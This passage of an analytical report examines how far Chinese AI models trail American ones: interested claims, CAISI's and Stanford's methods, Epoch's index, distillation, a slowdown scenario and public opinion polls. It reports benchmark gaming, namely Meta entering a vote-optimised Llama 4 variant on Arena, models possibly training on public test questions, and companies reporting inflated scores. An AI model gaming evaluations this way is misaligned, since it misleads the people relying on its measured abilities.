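| About 2023 | Leahy: "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries" | Opposed an AI race | Neither | Too low, if it was about the future |
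| 2024 | Jacob Helberg, member of a congressional commission: "China is racing towards AGI" | Adviser to the head of Palantir, a defence contractor | Neither | No evidence in the commission's report |
| 2025 | AI Futures Project: China three to six months behind through 2028 | Favoured stricter chip controls | Date, and gap in months | On course after K3 |
| April 2026 | Bessent: United States three to six months ahead | Member of the government | Gap in months | Fits most estimates after K3 |
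| June 2026 | Sacks: United States six to nine months ahead | AI investor; opposed regulation | Gap in months | Reasonable then, probably too long after K3 |
| June 2026 | Musk: Chinese match for Fable 5 in early 2027 | Owned a rival company | Date only | Too late if K3 counts, otherwise open |
| July 2026 | Axios: "China just erased America's AI lead" | Dramatic news attracts readers | Mainly one company's tests | Too high |

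The claims without a date or measure match their speakers' interests most closely. Altman and Helberg wanted the government to do more and described a Chinese effort that they didn't document, while Leahy wanted less of a race and saw no rival. The claims with a number show no such pattern. Sacks had the most to gain from calling the American lead small, because he used the Chinese threat to argue against regulation, yet his estimate in June was one of the larger ones. This resembles the missile gap, in which the Air Force's forecasts differed most from the CIA's where there was the least evidence to constrain them. But ten claims are far too few to establish a pattern, and they are not a random sample, since journalists mostly repeat striking claims.

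The AI Futures Project's forecast also shows that a claim can be right for the wrong reason. In its scenario, China stays close because it starts pooling its computing power in one national project in 2026. Transformer reported that year that the government had made no concerted move to do so. Chinese companies still stayed about as close as forecast.

People's interests show more clearly in the lessons they drew from K3 than in their estimates of the gap. Sacks blamed American regulation and proposed the same remedy he had proposed for years, as Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) noted. According to The Next Web, the investor Vinod Khosla agreed and added that immigration policy was scaring away talent, while Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, wanted Congress to investigate why American companies were spending so much. Amodei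 asked for tighter chip controls, action against the copying of American models, and mandatory safety tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). His company had been asking for these measures before K3 came out.

This doesn't prove bias, since a good argument for immigration is still good after a Chinese company releases a model. A better check is to ask what each person would have said if K3 had failed, which is the question that reduced bias in the experiment by Lord and colleagues. Anthropic comes close to answering it in its May paper. The company calls chip controls "incredibly successful" because China lacks computing power, and says that Chinese companies stay close partly because the controls have loopholes. Either a wide gap or a narrow one would therefore support the policy it favors.

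Anthropic could still be right, because a policy can slow a rival without stopping it. The paper reports that executives at leading Chinese AI companies complain of chip shortages, which is better evidence that the controls work than the size of the gap is. But Gordon reports that the Chinese food delivery company Meituan trained a large model entirely on Chinese chips. The policy can be tested only if its supporters say in advance what gap they expect with and without the loopholes.

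### Lobbying with the race

Transformer traces how American companies have used fear of China since 2017. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after a scandal over the misuse of its users' data, and warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 opponents of a California bill on safety testing set up a website with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and told Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

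Defense contractors used the argument to ask for money. Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million contract from the Defense Department in 2022, and the department's annual request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The lobbying may have helped, but it is unclear how much, because the military had its own reasons to want AI.

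When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules on training data. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

Anthropic and Nvidia both started from the idea of a race with China but argued for opposite policies. Anthropic argued that the United States should keep its chips from China in order to win, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, argued that the United States would win by selling them. A government therefore can't choose between these policies based only on the idea of a race.

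Transformer also has a stake. Its main funder supported research groups that shaped President Biden's chip controls and, as the article discloses, has close links with Anthropic. The article draws on a paper its author was writing with other opponents of the idea of a race. The article acknowledges that some advocates sincerely believe in the threat.

They reply that the threat is real and the profit is incidental. In its paper, Anthropic describes how the Chinese government uses AI to censor speech and to watch ethnic minorities in Xinjiang, and says that the Chinese military has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic also asks what would have happened if a Chinese company had been the first to build Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself. If these dangers are real, it doesn't matter who makes money by pointing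 them out. In 1960 the US Army and Navy had an obvious interest in low estimates of Soviet missile numbers, but their estimates were the most accurate.

One test of whether an interest is incidental is whether people also support policies that would cost them money. After K3, Amodei said he did not want to ban open-weight models, although a ban would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. He also wanted mandatory safety tests for closed models such as Anthropic's own. David Sacks argues that large companies make such proposals because they want rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Support for costly policies is some evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can still overrate a threat.

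### Three claims that people merge

Much of the American debate treats three claims as one: that Chinese AI is close to American AI, that China is racing to build AGI, and that the United States must therefore speed up. Each needs different evidence. The first is about what Chinese models can do, and K3 strengthened the evidence for it.

K3 is much weaker evidence that China is racing for AGI, because a company can build an excellent model to make money or to keep up with competitors. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI its top recommendation. Helberg, one of its members, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. But the commission's 793-page report mentioned AGI only a few times, always in the parts recommending the American programme, and gave no evidence of a Chinese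 one.

The evidence since then is mixed. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. But the heads of the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all said they want to build AGI. After visiting several Chinese companies, Lambert concluded in Interconnects that most of them want to build the best intelligence they can, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do. So some Chinese companies may be racing while their government pursues something else. The government could also change its mind, or be hiding its plans.

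Even if China is close and racing, that doesn't mean the United States should speed up. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin, a technology executive who spent 35 years helping American companies do business in China, puts the gap at only two to three months, an estimate made before K3 and smaller than most made after it. He still wants safety talks with China and narrower export controls, and argues that sensible regulation would not slow the United States down. His career gives him a reason to favour cooperation, but his position is consistent. Anthropic, which also thinks China is close, argues that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to skip safety precautions. It wants to avoid such a race by limiting China's access to chips and American models.

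The full argument is also less likely to be right than any of its parts. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that China is close, a 40% chance that it is racing for AGI if it is close, and a 50% chance that speeding up is the best response if both are true. The chance that the argument holds is then 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 16%. Speeding up might still be wise for other reasons, such as finding new medicines sooner, but a good Chinese score on a coding test is not evidence for those.

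## The 2026 dispute over how far Chinese models trail

Two estimates in 2026 gave different impressions of how far Chinese AI trails American AI, even though anyone can test a released model. In April, Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7%, which Caixin Global (2026) reported as near parity. Just over two weeks later, CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek's new V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. Both figures are defensible, so people could cite a respectable source whether they wanted China to be close or far behind.

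### How CAISI reached eight months

CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro and several American models on nine benchmarks in five fields. Two were held out, meaning their makers keep them private so that models can't train on them. One, PortBench, is CAISI's own test of rewriting programs in a different programming language. The other is a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, although a few outside companies may have seen those. Keeping questions private matters because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many models may have trained on the public questions that evaluators use, and most developers don't track or disclose this.

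The table compares V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% (estimated from some of the tasks) | 39 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% | 6 |
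| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 96% | 3 |

CAISI combined the scores with a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student of unknown ability, θ, and each task as an exam question of unknown difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is then

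p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. This puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. CAISI's comparison over time covers 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

Every additional 200 points on CAISI's scale triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

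To convert the gap from points to months, CAISI looked for the date when American models had been as good as V4 Pro. The closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a much smaller gap, putting V4 Pro level with two American models that were only about two months old. CAISI got the same result when it repeated DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond test, so it does not appear to have caught DeepSeek inflating its scores. The two estimates differ because CAISI and DeepSeek used different sets of tests. DeepSeek's report did not include the three tests on which V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 30 points, though it could hardly have included one of them, PortBench, which CAISI keeps private.

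Those three tests account for most of the gap. V4 Pro trailed by an average of 35 points on them and by only 4 on the other six. It may have trained on questions like those in the public tests, which would inflate its scores there. The mathematics tests have also become too easy to separate the best models, because a model that scores 96% can't trail by much. Test secrecy can't fully explain the gap, since the widest gap is on the hacking test, which CAISI built from challenges on a public platform.

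The average gap also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. V4 Pro trails by an average of 14 points if each benchmark counts equally, and by 20 if each field counts equally, because the three mathematics tests then count as one. CAISI weighted fields equally when it fitted its scale.

### How Stanford reached 2.7%

Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a public website where visitors ask two unnamed models the same question and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players. Stanford took the highest-rated model from each country and expressed the difference between their ratings as a percentage.

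A rating gap expressed as a percentage depends on where the scale starts. Suppose the American model has a rating of 1,500 and the Chinese one 1,460. The gap is 40 points, or 2.7%, and on the usual chess scale it means that visitors prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave that prediction unchanged but shrink the percentage gap to 1.6%.

CAISI's scale uses nearly the same unit as Arena's, with 400 points multiplying the odds by about ten. The gap was roughly 40 points on Arena and 460 at CAISI. Part of the difference is timing, because Stanford published its figure before GPT-5.5 came out, but most of it probably comes from the tasks. Arena's visitors often ask questions that both models can answer well, and then they may vote on tone or layout. CAISI's hardest tests require a model to break into software or rewrite a whole program.

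Companies can also tune a model to win votes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick optimised for conversational style, which differed substantially from the version it released.

### Narrow in points, wide in months

A gap in months is easier to picture than a gap in points, but there are several ways to calculate it. These four scores come from the Capabilities Index published by Epoch AI:

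| Model | Country | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | United States | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 |

On 23 April Kimi K2.6, then the best Chinese model on the index, trailed GPT-5.5 Pro by 7.8 points, or about 5%. That sounds like near parity. In months, the same scores give at least three answers:

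- **Five months**, by Epoch's method. Epoch AI asks how long ago the best American model was last no better than the best Chinese one, ignoring differences of up to a point. That ended when Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November.
- **Six and a half months**, at the usual speed of progress. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.
- **Eight and a half months**, counting from the release of an American model with a similar score, in this case GPT-5.

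The 5% gap depends on where the scale starts. Epoch set the scale by fixing an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If it had chosen 30 and 50, the best American and Chinese models would have been 13% apart.

Measuring the gap in months doesn't require an arbitrary zero, but the difference in capability that a month represents depends on how fast the field is moving. scaling01 estimates that the length of the software tasks AI can handle doubles about every four months. If so, a model eight months behind can handle tasks only a quarter as long.

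### Cost, secrecy and copying

The gap also depends on whether price counts. In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, NIST reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. But in 2026 CAISI found that V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model it chose for comparison, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind but much cheaper, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A company that wants the most ability per dollar might reasonably regard China as ahead.

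CAISI compares only public models, and American companies keep some of their best ones private. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a short online post, shows how much this can matter. Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 54 on an index where Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, scored 53, which suggests a gap of less than two months. But Anthropic already had its more powerful Mythos model in February, and the post puts the true gap at about six months on this basis alone. Counting unreleased models makes sense for a government that worries about secret capabilities. But American analysts are likely to know more about unreleased American models than about unreleased Chinese ones, so including them tends to widen the estimated gap whether or not China is further behind.

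The most heated disagreement is about distillation, or training one model on another's output. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models to train Chinese ones, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of doing this, but analysts told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, that distillation wasn't the only explanation for China's progress.

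How good a Chinese model is today doesn't depend on whether it learned through distillation, since a model like V4 Pro solves the same problems either way. But distillation matters for forecasts, because a company that relies on copying may struggle if the copying stops or if there is nothing new to copy.

It also lets American readers accept a high Chinese score without being impressed by it. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party attributed much of China's "apparent progress" to capabilities extracted from American models. In the same report, their chairmen warned that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds" in areas such as cybersecurity. These statements are consistent, because a copied model can still be dangerous. But the chairmen based their warning on an American company's September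 report that a Chinese model could attack software about as well as Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That suggests a lead of about five months, only slightly shorter than six.

### Scores that companies report themselves

People often suspect Chinese companies in particular of exaggerating their benchmark scores. The best evidence against this comes from SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a website presenting the results of a research training project. The researchers found 194 cases in which a company and an independent tester had reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark. The companies' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). The difference in this gap between American and Chinese companies was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.29).

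These 194 comparisons could easily miss a difference of a point or two, so they don't show that the two countries' companies exaggerate equally. They are also a tiny and unusual sample of published scores. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) counted almost 50,000 pairings of a model with a benchmark and found that 98.2% of them had results from only one party.

The five points may not all be exaggeration, since companies may be better than outsiders at getting the best out of their own models. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because it uses different instructions, software and limits on how much text a model can produce.

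If all companies' self-reported scores are five points too high, the gaps between them are still roughly right. The gap is wrong when someone compares a Chinese company's own score with an independent score for an American model, or the reverse. Five points is more than V4 Pro's average gap on the six tests where it did best, so this mistake could make a small American lead look like a Chinese one.

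### Evaluators with a stake

CAISI has a conflict of interest, because its mission and leadership give it a reason to find a wide gap between American and Chinese models. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, describes it as a key part of its efforts "to secure and advance American leadership in AI". When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees NIST, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

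In CAISI's defence, it publishes its scores and formula, so outsiders can see how much the result depends on the weights. It also committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's results. And it reported findings that an agency looking only for American superiority might have left out, including V4 Pro's lower costs and near-perfect scores in mathematics.

The commitment stopped CAISI from dropping a test on which V4 Pro did well, but it is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because CAISI already knew where Chinese models were weak. Its 2025 evaluation had found the largest gaps in hacking and software engineering, and it used new tests in both fields for V4 Pro. CAISI also had a good reason to drop a general knowledge test, even though doing so widened the average gap. When it evaluated an earlier Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025, that test barely distinguished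 the model from GPT-5 (89.3% against 89.8%).

Outside partners are a better safeguard. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, K3 never gained full control of its target in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

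Britain is an American ally, so it isn't a neutral judge either. But Moonshot has published K3's weights, so anyone with enough computing power, including a Chinese university, can repeat the public benchmark. The bigger limitation is that the assessment covers only hacking, where V4 Pro trailed by the most. Its estimate of K3's overall hacking ability also has a wide margin of error because the estimate relies on that one benchmark.

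This makes the assessment a poor test of K3's general ability. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire contrasted the assessment with Moonshot's claim that K3 was comparable to the best American models. Both could be correct, since a model can match them at everyday coding and still be much worse at breaking into networks.

Chinese state media also have a stake and cite respectable figures. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%, "the lowest on record". The figure came from Bloomberg Intelligence, an American research firm, which had put the gap at 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May. The newspaper also cited Stanford's AI Index and a count showing that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. That count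 measures popularity, which depends a good deal on price.

Like Lutnick, the newspaper chose measures that suited its side. This doesn't require lying, and the editors may sincerely think percentages are the natural measure. But one of its figures looks wrong. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. Epoch's index has shown a gap of at most 14 months since 2023. Zhang may have had a different measure in mind, but exaggerating the old gap makes China's progress look more impressive.

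### The gap in autumn 2026

Epoch's figures are the best available for tracking the gap over time because Epoch uses one method throughout. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and never by less than four. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight points. The gap therefore seems to have narrowed, although Epoch noted that eight points was about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

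The estimates from later in the year are mixed. K3 ranked third in the world on one widely used index in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). It fell because American companies had released new models. The report of a record low of 3% came three weeks after the September ranking.

By late November the news was about delays to Chinese models. New American rules had restricted Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to distil. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), these changes were delaying flagship models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months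 behind. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot, which usually leaves about six months between major releases, expected the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it lost all access to overseas computing power.

A longer wait between models would widen the measured gap even if each new model were as close to the American frontier as the last. In the previous section's example, the gap grew from four months to almost ten before the next release. With a 12-month wait, it would grow to almost 16, though other Chinese companies would probably release a model in the meantime.

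These are forecasts, and the people making them have interests. A Chinese company that wants chips or money from its government has a reason to describe the restrictions as crippling, and the American officials who imposed them have a reason to believe it. But a company trying to attract customers and investors would normally rather not announce delays, so Moonshot's warning deserves some weight. GLM-5.5's release date will be easy to check.

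### What if American companies slowed down?

The present gap is the wrong measure for some decisions. In 2026, after AI agents repeatedly broke into other organisations' computers, several American technology leaders called for slower development of the most powerful models. Whether a slowdown would let China catch up depends on how Chinese companies make progress, which a benchmark can't show.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They distinguish China's homegrown capabilities, which come from its own chips, researchers and data, from those it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage.

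A calculation shows why the distinction matters. Suppose China is eight months behind and both countries are moving at the same speed. If American companies then work at half speed for a year, they make six months of progress.

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress | Chinese progress in that year | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months' worth | 2 months |
| 40% | 9.6 months' worth | 4.4 months |
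| All | 6 months' worth | 8 months |

The calculation assumes that the dependent share slows down as soon as the Americans do. But Chinese companies could keep learning for a while from existing American models, so the gap would probably shrink by more than the last two rows show.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried about the gap in models because the American lead in computing power is much larger, at about nine to one. Even if the models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast with equally good models. Parrack therefore thinks American companies could give up part of their lead and still keep pace with China using a fraction of their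 chips.

The argument has weak points, some of which Parrack discusses. China could pool its computing power, export controls could fail, or stolen model weights could erase an American lead overnight. All three writers favour slowing down, or at least assume that it would improve safety, so they have a motive to conclude that the US could do it without China racing ahead. Their opponents have a motive to conclude the opposite. Unlike the size of the present gap, the share of Chinese progress that would continue without American help could settle the question, but nobody has a reliable estimate of it.

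### Limiting the freedom to choose

Motivated reasoning can influence which benchmarks an analyst reports. An analyst who picked three of CAISI's nine tests after seeing the results could report an average gap anywhere from 2 to 35 points. Choosing the tests in advance prevents this. It works better if the evaluator also fixes the weights and the method of converting points into months, and if people who expect different answers help choose the tests.

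Another precaution is to hide a model's nationality from whoever grades its answers. This matters for essays and long reports, which take judgment to grade, but not for mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Evaluators increasingly use AI models as graders. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested four AI models by asking how far they agreed with various statements. All four agreed less when told the author was from China than when told nothing about the author. The overall effect was largest, at about 6%, for the model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. On politics and international relations, Grok 2, an American model, lowered its agreement by 14%.

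The graders in that experiment judged opinions attributed to people, so the effect might be smaller or absent on a marked coding task. The result still suggests that choosing a grader from a particular country doesn't prevent bias, since the Chinese model was the most biased against Chinese authors.

People may be less sensitive to the label, at least when they judge whether a model works. In the experiment reported in *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), researchers told participants which country a chatbot came from, and the chatbot then tried to change their minds. Calling it Chinese made no significant difference to how far they changed their views, though the researchers had expected more resistance. The label reduced the kind of trust people place in another person, but had no detectable effect on trust in the chatbot's ability to do its job. If this result carries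 over to ratings of quality, a Chinese label would hurt a model's reputation for honesty more than its reputation for skill.

Hiding the label takes so little effort that it is worth doing, even though a grader may still recognise a model from its style or from what it refuses to discuss. Hiding the label also doesn't correct for an unfair choice of tests.

Evaluators can also publish several measures side by side. SPAR did this and found gaps ranging from 1.4% to 6.8%. A range is less quotable than a single number, but it makes it harder for officials to treat the most convenient figure as the only one. An honest summary of V4 Pro would have been that it matched the best American models in competition mathematics, was slightly behind them in science and far behind in hacking, and cost less than an American model of similar ability.

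## Public beliefs about national standing in the United States and China

Most people have never read a benchmark report, so their beliefs about which country leads in AI come from the news, politicians, the products they use and perhaps their own hopes. If people simply favored their own country, most Americans would say that the United States leads and most Chinese people would say that China does. American polls from 2026 give this idea only limited support. Surveys in China support it more strongly, but they covered the country's reputation rather than its technology.

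### Two American polls from the same month

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a late June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults in which three times as many people said China was more advanced in developing AI as said the United States was. A week before that survey began, Politico published nearly the opposite result from the London consultancy Public First's poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Wilkins's *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI* gives the American figures.

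| Answer | Pew | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| United States ahead | 12% | 51% |
| China ahead | 36% | 24% |
| About equal | 18% | No such answer reported |
| Not sure or don't know | 33% | 25% |

The two polls offered different answer options. Pew Research Center's (2026) questionnaire included "about equally advanced" and "Not sure", and it rotated the order of the two countries so that neither benefited from being listed first. Public First's three figures add up to 100%, so its respondents apparently could not answer that the countries were tied.

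The lack of a tie option in Public First's poll can't explain most of the difference from Pew's. Even if everyone who told Pew the countries were level had picked the United States instead, along with enough unsure respondents to cut the unsure share to 25%, the share choosing the United States would have risen from 12% to only 38%, well short of Public First's 51%. Removing the option also shouldn't lower China's share, because people who chose China when they could have called it a tie would presumably still choose China. Yet China's share was 12 points lower in Public First's poll.

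The wording probably matters more. Pew asked which country was more advanced in "developing" AI, while press reports describe Public First's question as asking about capability and innovation, or about which country is the dominant AI power. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT and the money American companies spend might call the United States dominant and still suspect that Chinese engineers are moving faster. The two pollsters may also have reached different kinds of people.

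Other polls show that answers depend heavily on the question. In May YouGov asked 1,068 American citizens to rate each country's AI research separately against the rest of the world, and 48% rated China's above average, the same share as for the United States. *Poll* (2026) reported that in an online survey Public First ran for Politico in February, most Americans rated American technology, including AI, above Chinese technology. That agrees with Public First's later result, but a quirk of the firm's samples or wording could have affected both surveys.

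Pew's poll is good evidence that few Americans firmly believe their country is ahead, since only 12% said so when they could easily avoid choosing. Public First asked the question in all 15 countries, so its poll is more useful for comparing them. Neither poll reliably measures how many Americans think China leads.

### Do people flatter their own country?

In Public First's poll, Americans were about twice as likely as people in allied countries to say the United States was ahead in AI. The share who said so was 27% in Canada and France, 26% in Britain and, according to Dahlkamp (2026) in *People around the world see a winner on AI*, 23% in Germany. This gap is what one would expect if Americans flattered their own country. However, The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* overstates the contrast by reporting that a "clear majority" chose China in 11 countries. Wilkins's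 figures for China are below half in Canada and France (40%), Britain (44%) and Mexico (49%).

The difference may have causes other than national loyalty. Most respondents in Japan, India and Vietnam also put the United States ahead, and loyalty to their own countries doesn't explain that. All three countries have territorial disputes with China, so respondents there may have their own reasons to hope that China is behind, or their news may cover American companies more than Chinese ones.

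America's allies are not neutral judges either. In July, Schulman, Silver and colleagues (2026) reported in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* that a survey of three dozen countries also found more confidence in Xi Jinping than in Donald Trump. A Canadian who is angry about American tariffs might enjoy saying that China is winning.

Public First did not poll in China, as the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* notes, so the most useful comparison is missing. Researchers who ran parallel surveys in both countries found that each public trusted its own government most on AI and the rival's least. But people can distrust a government and still think its engineers are excellent.

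Pew's results show that Americans can't be counted on to say they are winning, but the results don't rule out national bias. People can rate their country lower than the evidence warrants and still rate it higher than they would if they were foreigners.

### Fear, headlines, ignorance and party

Fear of a rival could make the rival seem stronger. Gallup found that 87% of Americans think foreign governments are at least somewhat likely to use AI to attack the United States within two decades. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), a survey of 2,000 people, 38% rated their concern about China becoming the world leader in AI at ten out of ten. People who knew more about AI were neither more nor less worried, which RAND takes as a sign that the concern is about China in general.

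Groups in Pew's survey that cared more about American leadership were less likely to think China was ahead. Half of men called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 36% of women, and men were less likely than women to say that China was more advanced (31% against 41%). Republicans differed from Democrats in the same way. This pattern fits pride better than fear as an explanation. However, caring about leadership is not the same as being afraid, and group averages can't show what individuals were thinking.

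News coverage plausibly influenced the poll answers. In April, Fortune's *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported findings from Stanford's AI Index. Taken literally, the headline meant that the United States was still slightly ahead, so a careful reader should have told Pew that the countries were about equal. Twice as many people chose China as chose that answer, and they may have remembered which country was gaining but forgotten which was ahead. Kimi K3 can't have influenced either June poll, because it came out in July.

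Ignorance accounts for many of the "not sure" answers. About half of American adults don't use chatbots at all, according to a June report by Pew Research Center (2026). In the survey on the AI race, people who did and did not use chatbots differed as follows:

| | Use chatbots | Don't use chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| United States more advanced | 16% | 9% |
| About equal | 20% | 16% |
| China more advanced | 36% | 36% |
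| Not sure | 28% | 38% |

The belief that China leads was equally common among people who use AI and people who don't, which suggests that it does not come mainly from unfamiliarity with the technology. But using a chatbot teaches people little about which country is ahead, and feeling informed about AI may not make them much better at judging this. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) found that 68% of adults described themselves as very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI in the same month. Some of the 36% who chose China were probably guessing. Paying respondents for correct answers and for admitting ignorance, as Bullock and colleagues did, would show how many, but neither poll did this.

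Party loyalty also seems to matter. Among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, 43% said China was more advanced and 9% said the United States was. Among Republicans, the figures were 30% and 17%. That month Trump had said, "We are leading China by a lot." Democrats may be reluctant to agree with the president, while Republicans may want to.

The partisan difference extends beyond AI. In January, Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see the United States as being in decline. The share of Democrats who told Pew Research Center that the country was losing ground in science rose by 28 points between 2023 and 2025. Some of them may have wanted to think badly of a country run by their opponents, but they may also have been responding to real changes in science policy. Party can't be the main explanation for the AI result, since even Republicans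 chose China over the United States by nearly two to one.

Americans were already pessimistic a year earlier. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports that only 15% were confident their country would have the most advanced AI in a decade, whereas nearly half of Americans in 1965 thought they were ahead of Russia in space. The comparison exaggerates the decline in confidence, because the 1965 question was about the present and the newer one was about ten years ahead. A person could easily think the United States leads today but doubt that it will in 2035.

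A survey can measure national overconfidence only if its questions have definite answers, and it is also hard to say how many of Pew's respondents were wrong. Most tests in June put the best American models a few months ahead of the best Chinese ones, so anyone thinking of those models should not have chosen China. But "developing artificial intelligence" could also refer to patents, research papers or factory robots, and Rogelberg reports that China leads in all three.

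### Chinese beliefs about China's reputation

The political scientist Haifeng Huang asked Chinese people to guess the results of opinion polls about China. Comparing their guesses with the published results shows how much they overrate their country's reputation.

In March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic was starting and China's image abroad was suffering, 2,330 people took a pilot survey of six questions, each with six possible numbers as answers. Their median guess for the share of Hong Kong residents with a favourable view of the mainland government was 56.6%, while the true figure was 22.6%. They also guessed how many people in Taiwan wanted reunification, how Western and developing countries saw China, and how users of the film website IMDb had rated *Amazing China*, a patriotic documentary. Huang subtracted each person's underestimates from their overestimates and found that 97.5%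 overestimated China's reputation on balance. About 61% guessed too high on all six questions.

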